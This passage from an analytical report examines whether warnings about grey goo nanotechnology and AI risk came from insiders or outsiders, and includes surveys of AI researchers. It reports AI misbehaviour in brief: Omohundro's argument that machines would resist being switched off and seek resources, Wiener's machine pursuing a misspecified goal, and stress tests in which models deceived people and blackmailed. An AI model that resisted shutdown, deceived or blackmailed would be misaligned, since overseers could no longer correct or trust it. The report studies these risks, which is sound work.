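Drexler was also the technology's chief promoter. In 2003 he wrote that he had argued from the beginning that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. Rowland wanted people to stop making CFCs, whereas Drexler's warning was also a reason to fund the work he favoured. We therefore can't treat the warning as testimony against his own interest, though that doesn't make it insincere.

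### Joy's essay

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He never finished his doctorate because so many people wanted the software. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology together because each might produce something dangerous that could copy itself. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, whereas one robot can become many.

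Joy read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and enjoyed it, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronic circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and found the dangers greater than he remembered. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

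Hasslacher's news gave only weak support for Joy's conclusion. A molecule that switches a current is a component, and making one is not much progress toward a machine that gathers raw material and copies itself. Joy also expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within the decade, but it did not.

Joy went further than Drexler on policy. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of defensive nanomachines, but Joy thought that such a shield might attack the biosphere. He asked instead for "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether, and took as his model the American decision to abandon biological weapons. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme, about two months before the essay appeared, so Joy was asking for nearly the opposite of government policy.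 He called himself a generalist in the subject and asked whether that was a reason to discount his worries.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are closed cages of carbon atoms. He had campaigned for the federal programme, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the subject. In September 2001 he attacked the book's central idea in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in Scientific American. According to the subtitle, Drexler's robots would never arrive.

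Smalley made two objections. The first, which he called the fat fingers problem, is that a chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the site, perhaps a dozen, so a machine controlling it would need a finger for each. Fingers are themselves made of atoms, and that many will not fit into a space about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. The second, the sticky fingers problem, is that a finger would bond to the atom it was carrying and could not reliably release it.

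Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and existing bonds would hold the atoms within each molecule in place. Enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins.

*Chemical & Engineering News* printed this letter with three more. Smalley took up the mention of enzymes. He asked where the machine would get them and how it would replace damaged ones, and he pointed out that life has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, which limits what they can build. (This was too strong: Alexander Klibanov, a chemist at MIT, had shown in the 1980s that some of them work in organic solvents. But an enzyme in a solvent is still a long way from an assembler.)

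Drexler replied that his design contained no enzymes. It was a desktop factory in which conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices that pressed them together. This would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules away from those they weren't meant to react with. He calculated that suitably chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

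Smalley's closing argument was probably his best. During a reaction, all the atoms have to move along a particular path from the old arrangement to the new one, and a robot arm can push in only a few directions. He agreed that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but said it would usually be an unwanted one. He expected the list of products that could be made reliably this way to be "very, very short".

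Drexler and Smalley really disagreed about the length of that list, and four letters could not settle it. Drexler had calculations but no working device. Smalley had long experience of molecules not reacting as planned, but he offered no proof that every route was closed, and he treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission of defeat. The New Atlantis (2004) held that no one had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler since he set out his ideas in detail. But the burden of proof normally falls on the person proposing a machine, not on the critics. In 2006 the National Research Council, the research arm of the American academies, reviewed the matter for Congress. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing would achieve, and recommended experiments.

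None of this was about whether replicators would be dangerous. If Smalley was right they could not exist, and the question did not arise.

### Chemistry or engineering

Smalley and Drexler each treated the other as an outsider to the relevant field. Smalley wrote that he had led Drexler into a room "to talk about real chemistry" and that Drexler had walked out, back to his "mechanical world". Drexler wrote that Smalley's questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering", a subject in which a Nobel Prize for fullerenes gives no special standing. *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a commentary on the exchange, reports that Drexler's followers called Smalley a dinosaur who was out of his depth, and compares Smalley's tone to that of a professor scolding a student.

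Gieryn described Victorian scientists using a similar method, and money was at stake in both cases. Smalley worried that frightening stories would turn the public against nanotechnology, and he had founded a company to sell carbon nanotubes. He told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children", after reading thirty school essays, nearly half of which assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. Drexler wanted a coordinated federal effort to build what he had designed.

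Journalists distinguished insiders from outsiders by reputation. A profile of Smalley in MIT Technology Review told readers that his ideas were not the ravings of a "trendy 'futurist'" and mentioned his Nobel Prize and his new $33 million research centre. But Drexler could have made the forecast it then reported, that controlling matter down to a few atoms would transform computing and medicine.

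Who counts as an outsider by field depends on which specialty one thinks studies the hazard. If it is the chemistry of reactions, Smalley was an insider and Drexler was at most a marginal one. If it is the design of molecular machines, Drexler had published on it for twenty years and Smalley had not.

### The two reports of 2004

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who studied nanotechnology policy, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in a journal of the Institute of Physics. They argued that factories with nanoscale parts could keep doubling in number by building more factories, without any part being able to survive on its own. Such a factory would need purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside, and would stop without them. It would also be simpler and more efficient than a free-living replicator, which would have to carry all its equipment with it.

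In its press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the institute described the paper as an admission that large-scale manufacture does not need self-replicating machines, and said that runaway replicators remain possible in theory, though nobody could build them with the tools of the time. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He said he had sketched a worst case in 1986 because he feared that readers would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks. Now he considered deliberate misuse the chief danger. He no longer thought that engineers would have a reason to build replicators and so might cause an accident, but he still held that physics allows such machines.

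The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, came out seven weeks later. Its urgent recommendations were for research into the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, which factories were already making, and for rules to control exposure to them. In an annex on grey goo, the working group reported that it had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. The group evidently did not count Drexler's theoretical papers as evidence, though one had appeared in the Royal Society's own *Philosophical Transactions*. The finding is a good measure of how far the idea was from accepted science, but weaker evidence about what might be built in fifty years.

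### What chemists have built since

Chemists have made progress with molecular machines, and three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for it. In 2013 a group at the University of Manchester made a small molecule that travels along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order, taking about 36 hours to join three. Other researchers have made DNA structures that copy themselves when someone supplies the parts and changes the conditions at each step. Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or the desktop factory, let alone a mechanical replicator that gets its own materials and energy from the environment. According to a review on the website Fourmilab of one of his later books, Drexler has since dropped the word "nanotechnology" and writes of "atomically precise manufacturing".

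The closest thing to Drexler's omnivorous "bacteria" that specialists now worry about is mirror bacteria, living cells made of mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such cells might escape the predators and immune systems that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody has made mirror bacteria or Drexler's replicators. Drexler's book can't be credited with the mirror bacteria warning, because that warning was made separately and concerns living cells rather than machines.

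### False or untested

Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under a 60-ton truck, and no truck that heavy ever crosses it. Few people would call him wrong. But if nobody can build a 60-ton truck, and he spent years telling townspeople to prepare for one, they may fairly complain that he wasted their time.

The grey goo warning can be classified as false or as untested. Those who classify it as false can point out that forty years have passed without the harm, that Drexler regarded assemblers as inevitable, and that he later called the scenario obsolete. Those who classify it as untested can argue that he described what assemblers would do, and assemblers do not exist. There is also no mechanism to measure, whereas there was one for CFCs.

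Classifying a conditional warning as "untested" has a serious drawback, because the label can protect the warning forever. The claim about what the machine would do is separate from the forecast that it would arrive. The claim is untested for both men. Joy's forecast covered a period that ended in 2020, but he said only "quite likely", so the miss counts against him without quite refuting him. A forecast of nanotechnology that Eliezer Yudkowsky made at about the same time expired even sooner. Drexler said arrival was inevitable but gave no date, so no amount of waiting can refute him, and that does not count in his claim's favour.

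The warning has not held up, but "untested" is the most accurate entry for it, with a note beside Joy's name that his forecast failed. A tally that allowed only "right" and "wrong" would have to count both men as wrong, which would noticeably change the totals where few warners lacked a doctorate.

Drexler's second column in the scores shows later changes. Smalley is included as a critic and scored as of his 2001 article. Joy had recently co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology, but officials did not rely on that committee to judge nanotechnology.

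| Dimension | Drexler, 1986 | Drexler, by 2003 | Joy, 2000 | Smalley, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Outside: no doctorate | Inside: MIT doctorate | Outside: left Berkeley without a doctorate | Inside: professor of chemistry |
| Field | Undefined: no specialty yet | Inside for molecular machines, doubtful for chemistry | Outside: computer design | Inside for chemistry, outside for molecular machines |
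| Employment | Outside: loose tie to MIT | Outside: chaired the Foresight Institute | Outside, narrowly: advised on computing only | Inside: a leading voice in the federal programme |
| Funding | Undefined: no usual source yet | Outside: private donors | Outside: Sun Microsystems | Inside: federal grants |
| Stance | Inside: no policy to oppose | Outside: demanded a review and a different programme | Outside: demanded relinquishment | Inside: supported the programme |
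| Independent of developers | Doubtful: the technology's main advocate | No: his institute promoted it | Yes | No: founded a nanotube company |

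## AI risk warnings up to 2014

Bill Joy warned in 2000 about robots that could copy themselves. Alan Turing had told British radio listeners almost fifty years earlier that thinking machines might one day take control. Whether warnings about AI came from outsiders depends heavily on which of these or other people the history begins with.

Before 2014, officials rarely asked anyone whether intelligent machines would be dangerous, so strictly speaking there was no establishment, as with grey goo in 1986. The nearest equivalent was the leading computing and AI laboratories, which governments funded and consulted about what the machines could do. In this section, anyone who held a post at one of these laboratories counts as an insider.

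### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, predicted that learning machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another 1951 statement by Turing, that the new danger is "certainly something which can give us anxiety", and calls it a warning. The statement barely qualifies as a warning, because Turing thought the danger remote and didn't ask anyone to do anything about it.

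Turing had a doctorate from Princeton and was deputy director of Manchester University's computing laboratory, which ran on public and Royal Society money. In 1950 he had published the paper that proposed the Turing test. He was an insider, and he was also a developer, since his laboratory was building computers with the firm Ferranti.

Norbert Wiener (1960) gave a much fuller argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. He rejected the common assumption that a machine can only do what its makers put into it and must therefore stay under their control. His counterexample was a checkers program that recorded past games and changed the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

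Wiener argued that the programmer of a game-playing machine could eventually work out why it made a move, but perhaps not until long after the move mattered. People can't stop a machine in time if it works too fast for them to see that something is going wrong. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to train on war games, because there would not be enough real wars to learn from, and if the rules of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that we had better be sure we give a machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

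Wiener was a professor of mathematics at MIT with a doctorate from Harvard, and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His funding is harder to classify. The American military paid for much of the country's computing research, but Wiener had publicly refused to do military work since 1947, which probably makes him an outsider by funding and arguably by stance.

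I. J. Good was a mathematician with a Cambridge doctorate who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such task would design better machines, which would design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

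But Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building this machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book, Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually leave out both this opening and the proviso about docility. Good had sounded more worried in a 1959 lecture at IBM, where he said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote biographical notes for an award ceremony, which nobody read aloud. In them he said that "survival" in his opening sentence should probably be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

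In 1965 Good recommended the technology but mentioned a condition, much as Drexler later recommended assemblers. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, he held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, a government computing centre. He was an insider by his training, post and funding.

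### Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. Over the next few years he came to believe that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless its designers first worked out how to give it the right goals. According to Wikipedia's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he attended neither high school nor college, and the article's list of his academic publications begins in 2007. Donors funded the institute, so he was an outsider by credentials, employment and funding when he published his first long treatment of the problem in 2001. But he was not independent of people who hoped to develop the machine, because the institute still meant to build it.

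Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* describes what a machine would do in pursuit of almost any goal. A machine built only to win at chess can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and money, which would help it win. Omohundro warned that advanced systems would behave this way unless their designers took care to prevent it. He had a doctorate in physics from Berkeley, had taught computer science at the University of Illinois and had published on machine learning, but in 2008 he was running his own small company.

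In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged Omohundro's paper on AI drives much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Two of the three worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which took such dangers very seriously, so they had no obvious motive to weaken his claim.

The institute's director, Nick Bostrom, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that the first machine far more intelligent than people might gain decisive power over the world, and that without special effort its goals would not include human welfare. Bostrom had a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics and a chair at Oxford, but no post in an AI laboratory, and much of his institute's money came from philanthropists. He had been writing about the danger since about 2002,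 but classifying him as of then would change little, because he already had his doctorate and had no AI post.

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the most widely used textbook on AI. In May 2014 he and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, wrote in the *Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That November, on the website Edge, he gave one reason, which restated Wiener's argument about purposes in terms of optimisation. A system told to optimise some quantities will often push the ones its instructions omit to extreme values. For example, a delivery schedule designed only to save time will run the vans at top speed, whatever the risk to pedestrians.

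Russell had a doctorate from Stanford, many AI publications, a post in a leading department and federal grants. He was an insider by every test except possibly the test of field. He had also read the outsiders' work, since the 2009 edition of his textbook cites Yudkowsky and Omohundro on the risk. He later became a leading figure in the dispute among experts.

### The choice of a first warner

Wilks traces the idea of superintelligence back to Turing and Good, two distinguished mathematicians in well-funded laboratories. Clarke and Eddy, like Pessimists Archive, begin with Yudkowsky, a self-taught man living on donations. Neither starting point involves a factual error, but the choice affects whether the same worry is attributed to insiders or to an outsider.

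The first person to warn about AI counts as an outsider if the history begins in 1863 or 2001, but as an insider if it begins in 1951. Samuel Butler first suggested that machines might take over in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, when he was a sheep farmer with a degree in classics. Turing and Wiener both credit him with foreseeing the possibility.

One way to limit the choice is to specify the claim. Turing said that machines might take control but hardly explained what harm would follow. Wiener explained that a machine could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen purpose too fast for people to correct it. Yudkowsky added that the likely result was extinction, and that people would have to solve the problem before building the machine. A contributor to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, wrote in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* that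 Wiener's article overlapped strikingly with discussions there.

A warning can be borne out by its mechanism alone, so the person who first described the mechanism has the best claim to have warned first. That would be Wiener, who was an insider by training and position but probably not by funding. People who care about the forecast of extinction can reasonably start with Yudkowsky instead, but then they can't cite Turing's standing in support of that forecast, because Turing didn't make it.

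### Before there was a field

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and for decades afterwards no recognised specialty studied the dangers of advanced AI. Everyone from Turing to Omohundro is therefore "undefined" on the field dimension, under the same rule that applied to Mendel.

By 2014, people at Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes had written most of a small literature on the danger of AI. If insiders were defined as contributors to that literature, Bostrom would be an insider and Russell an outsider, because Russell had written a few textbook pages about the hazard but no research papers. Most people would find it odd to call Russell an outsider on AI. The literature also came mainly from people who already believed in the danger, so whether someone counted as an insider would depend partly on whether they agreed with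 the warning.

Outsiders could instead be defined relative to AI research. By that standard, Turing, Good, Omohundro and Russell were insiders because they had published on machine intelligence or learning, while Yudkowsky (in 2001) and Bostrom were outsiders. Wiener is harder to classify. He had been writing about control in machines since the 1940s, but John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth workshop, later wrote that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. This is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, and it makes Wiener an outsider to AI by its founder's choice.

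Publications in AI research measure skill at making machines work, which isn't obviously skill at foreseeing what machines will do once they are more intelligent than their makers. Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between experts and non-experts in predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They also compared the Dartmouth proposal with the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked AI research from the 1960s. They wrote that the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable by any reasonable test in advance, but that their predictions were wildly inaccurate and Dreyfus proved prescient. This comparison covers only two famous cases and concerns progress in AI rather than its dangers, but it is still a reason not to use publications in AI research as a measure of who can judge the hazard.

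### Yudkowsky as a Cassandra

Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings* devotes a chapter to Yudkowsky as someone whose warning might prove correct, as those of the book's vindicated experts did. The book assesses such people with a "Cassandra coefficient", which has 24 factors according to NDU Press (2017). Some factors describe the audience, such as "initial occurrence syndrome", the tendency to dismiss an event because it has never happened before. Others describe the warner, and Bayesian Investor lists "Proven Technical Expert", reliance on data and an off-putting personality among these.

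Yudkowsky easily meets some of the criteria. Clarke and Eddy call him divisive, his warning concerns something that has never happened, and by 2017 he had worked on the problem longer than almost anyone else. But a proven expert needs earlier work that other specialists could check, and Yudkowsky had neither built a successful AI system nor trained as a researcher. He also had little data, because nobody had a superintelligent machine to measure, whereas the O-ring engineers could point to damaged seals from earlier flights. MIT News reported that Clarke told an audience at MIT that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. Yudkowsky could invite people to find a flaw in his reasoning, but that is a weaker test, since two experts may disagree about an argument indefinitely.

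He is therefore an expert if long study is enough, but not if "proven" has its usual meaning. The factors that describe the audience don't help much, because people would also be slow to believe a false warning about something unprecedented.

Clarke and Eddy may have sensed that Yudkowsky needed support. Their book claims that nearly every computer scientist and neuroscientist with expertise in the field expects an intelligence explosion within seventy years, but Bayesian Investor puts the share at less than half. If the claim were true, Yudkowsky would be an unusual Cassandra, because nearly every expert would agree with one of his main premises. In their commentary, Clarke and Eddy also cite Hawking, a physicist, and wrongly call him a Nobel laureate.

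### His forecasting record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. He agreed that AI risk deserves serious attention, but argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. In April of that year, Yudkowsky had published a post, nominally an April Fool's joke, in which he called survival "unattainable" (Kraus 2025). Garfinkel thought the post had frightened people who were relying on Yudkowsky's judgement.

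Garfinkel considers two of Yudkowsky's predictions fairly clear failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and considered its deliberate misuse virtually certain. He wanted superintelligence to come first because he saw it as the only way to avoid destruction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humanity between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also planned a programming language called Flare and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

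Other examples are less clear. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which a few programmers in a basement have a deep insight and write an AI that can reprogram itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, and AI has since required enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's use of a theorem about rational choice. The theorem shows that an agent with suitably consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity. Critics, including Drexler, have objected that it is of little help in predicting how a real AI would behave.

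Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked. He says that a full survey would give a more favourable impression of Yudkowsky, that he had not read all the works he summarised, and that there was about an even chance he would later want to correct something. His list therefore can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. Clarke and Eddy's book has the opposite bias, because it selects past warnings that proved right.

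Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel anticipated this objection. He considers twenty old enough for the forecast to be informative, and he says Yudkowsky's later account of his mistakes explains why he was slow to worry about AI, but not why his forecasts were so confident. Yudkowsky has a better answer on the debate with Hanson. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players within days without studying any human games. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that this favoured his side, because a fairly simple design did not need accumulated human knowledge. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program used a great deal of specialised computing hardware.

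Defenders can also object that the list omits his best call, taking the danger seriously years before most AI researchers did. That counts as a success only if the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. He seems to have become more careful about dates. He told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew, but he was no less confident than before about how it would end.

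None of these criticisms depends on Yudkowsky's lack of a degree. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI and an insider by any test, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That forecast counts against Simon as much as the nanotechnology forecast counts against Yudkowsky. A track record is evidence about one person's judgement, whereas outsider status is evidence about that person only if other people in the same position have tended to be right or wrong.

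The table scores each person at the time of the warning listed beside his name. For field, the entry in brackets uses AI research as the substitute specialty. Field is undefined for Russell and Bostrom because the literature on the danger was still too small in 2014 to count as an established specialty.

| Person and date | Credentials | Field | Employment | Funding | Stance | Independent of developers |
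|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Inside | Undefined (inside) | Inside | Inside | Inside | No |
| Wiener, 1960 | Inside | Undefined (doubtful) | Inside | Probably outside | Doubtful: publicly refused military work | Funding yes, employment doubtful |
| Good, 1965 | Inside | Undefined (inside) | Inside | Inside | Inside | Yes, apart from earlier work for IBM |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Outside | Undefined (outside) | Outside | Outside | Probably inside | No: his institute meant to build AI |
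| Omohundro, 2008 | Inside | Undefined (inside) | Outside | Probably outside: his own company | Inside | Doubtful |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Inside | Undefined (outside) | Outside | Outside | Inside | Yes |
| Russell, 2014 | Inside | Undefined (inside) | Inside | Inside | Inside | Yes, unless university research counts as development |

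## AI risk warnings since 2015

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the press made too much of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In September 2016 he responded in MIT Technology Review with a poll of "the people who should really know", the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI awards the title for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years.

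According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its fellows a single anonymous question on Oren Etzioni's behalf. The question quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent "never". Etzioni concluded that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity.

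In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni's poll had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Etzioni had taken answers of "more than 25 years" as a lack of concern because he considered that "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell had given that answer himself, so the poll counted him as unworried even though he was one of the best-known people worried about AI. Dafoe and Russell wrote that dismissing risks because they are more than 25 years away would also mean ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

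In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several groups of experts when human-level AI would arrive and whether its effect on humanity would be harmful. The median answer gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. Most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed would have chosen "more than 25 years" if they agreed with that estimate. Dafoe and Russell report that, among the hundred most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad. Only 29 of the hundred answered, so this may mean as few as fifteen people.

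Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about risk should rest on data. His data showed one real disagreement with Bostrom, since the quarter of respondents who answered "never" had no reason to fear superintelligence. He also used the field dimension as a rule for deciding whom to believe, as Anderegg did for the climate. The rule excluded Bostrom, a philosopher, but not Russell.

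### What AI researchers say about the danger

AI Impacts, a small research group, has asked AI researchers about harm from AI four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. A quarter of the researchers gave at least 25 percent.

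Respondents disagreed about what to do about AI risk. When asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 round. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. The leader of the surveys replies to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate her methods. But the answers depend heavily on wording. In the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and of automating every occupation by 2098. People who give dates 56 years apart for two such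 similar events probably don't hold very firm views about either, and the same caution applies to the 10 percent.

Other surveys used different questions, and their results look contradictory. More than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main worry, and only 3 percent named a risk to humanity's existence, according to Portfolio. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on the newest poll, for which the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 percent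 found it not at all plausible.

Whatever the right number is, the published researchers who answer surveys take the danger more seriously than Etzioni thought experts did. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent is now close to the middle of this group, although someone who is nearly certain of extinction is still far from it.

### Does ignorance make people calm?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed were authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about a hundred were doctoral students. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample, or about ten people. He found most of them through the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for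 the survey.

Field asked how well respondents knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the tendency Omohundro described for machines with almost any goal to protect themselves. 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. The better people knew it, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only –0.23, which means the two answers share about 5 percent of their variation. Opinions differed more by familiarity with "scalable oversight", methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15 percent thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

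Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to take up safety research and learn its vocabulary, which would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern. The safety researchers in his sample strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated (an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5), while academics and engineers averaged 3.27 and 3.57. A few worried specialists may therefore account for some of the correlation.

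His survey also included an experiment that can help separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: an excerpt from Russell, Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance kept people calm, the first three should have made them more worried. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that a year's study would produce.

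There is some direct evidence that worried people seek out the subject. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience to estimate the probability of extinction or severe loss of power. The median answer was about 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023. The audience differed from the researchers in other ways too, but they answered before the event could influence them. Self-selection therefore seems better supported than the idea that learning about the subject makes people worried, though both may contribute. Measuring each effect would require questioning doctoral students before they choose a specialty and again some years later.

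### Machine learning or AI safety

By 2023 AI safety had its own papers, jobs and fellowships, so the field dimension no longer has to be scored "undefined". But the scores depend on which specialty is used. If it is machine learning, the pioneers of neural networks are insiders and Yudkowsky is an outsider. Using AI safety instead reverses the labels for Yudkowsky and most of the pioneers, including those who agree with him.

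This report defines the relevant field as the specialty that studies the hazard, which here points to AI safety. Field supports this choice with a remark by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control a superintelligent machine, that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. The comparison is fair but limited, because attackers test cybersecurity experts every day, while nobody has yet been able to test an expert on superintelligence. Knowing a specialty's terms doesn't show that someone understands the hazard either. The phrenologists of Edinburgh surely knew the terms of phrenology better than the anatomists did, but phrenology was wrong.

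Safety research has become more like an ordinary science since Bostrom's book. For instance, researchers at the AI company Anthropic have observed models deceiving people in stress tests and resorting to blackmail in simulated offices, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports. These experiments test current models in situations researchers set up, but anyone competent in machine learning can criticize them. Since neither safety research nor machine learning is clearly the only relevant specialty, the tables below give an entry for each.

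### From Hinton to the book

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 he left Google after ten years so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

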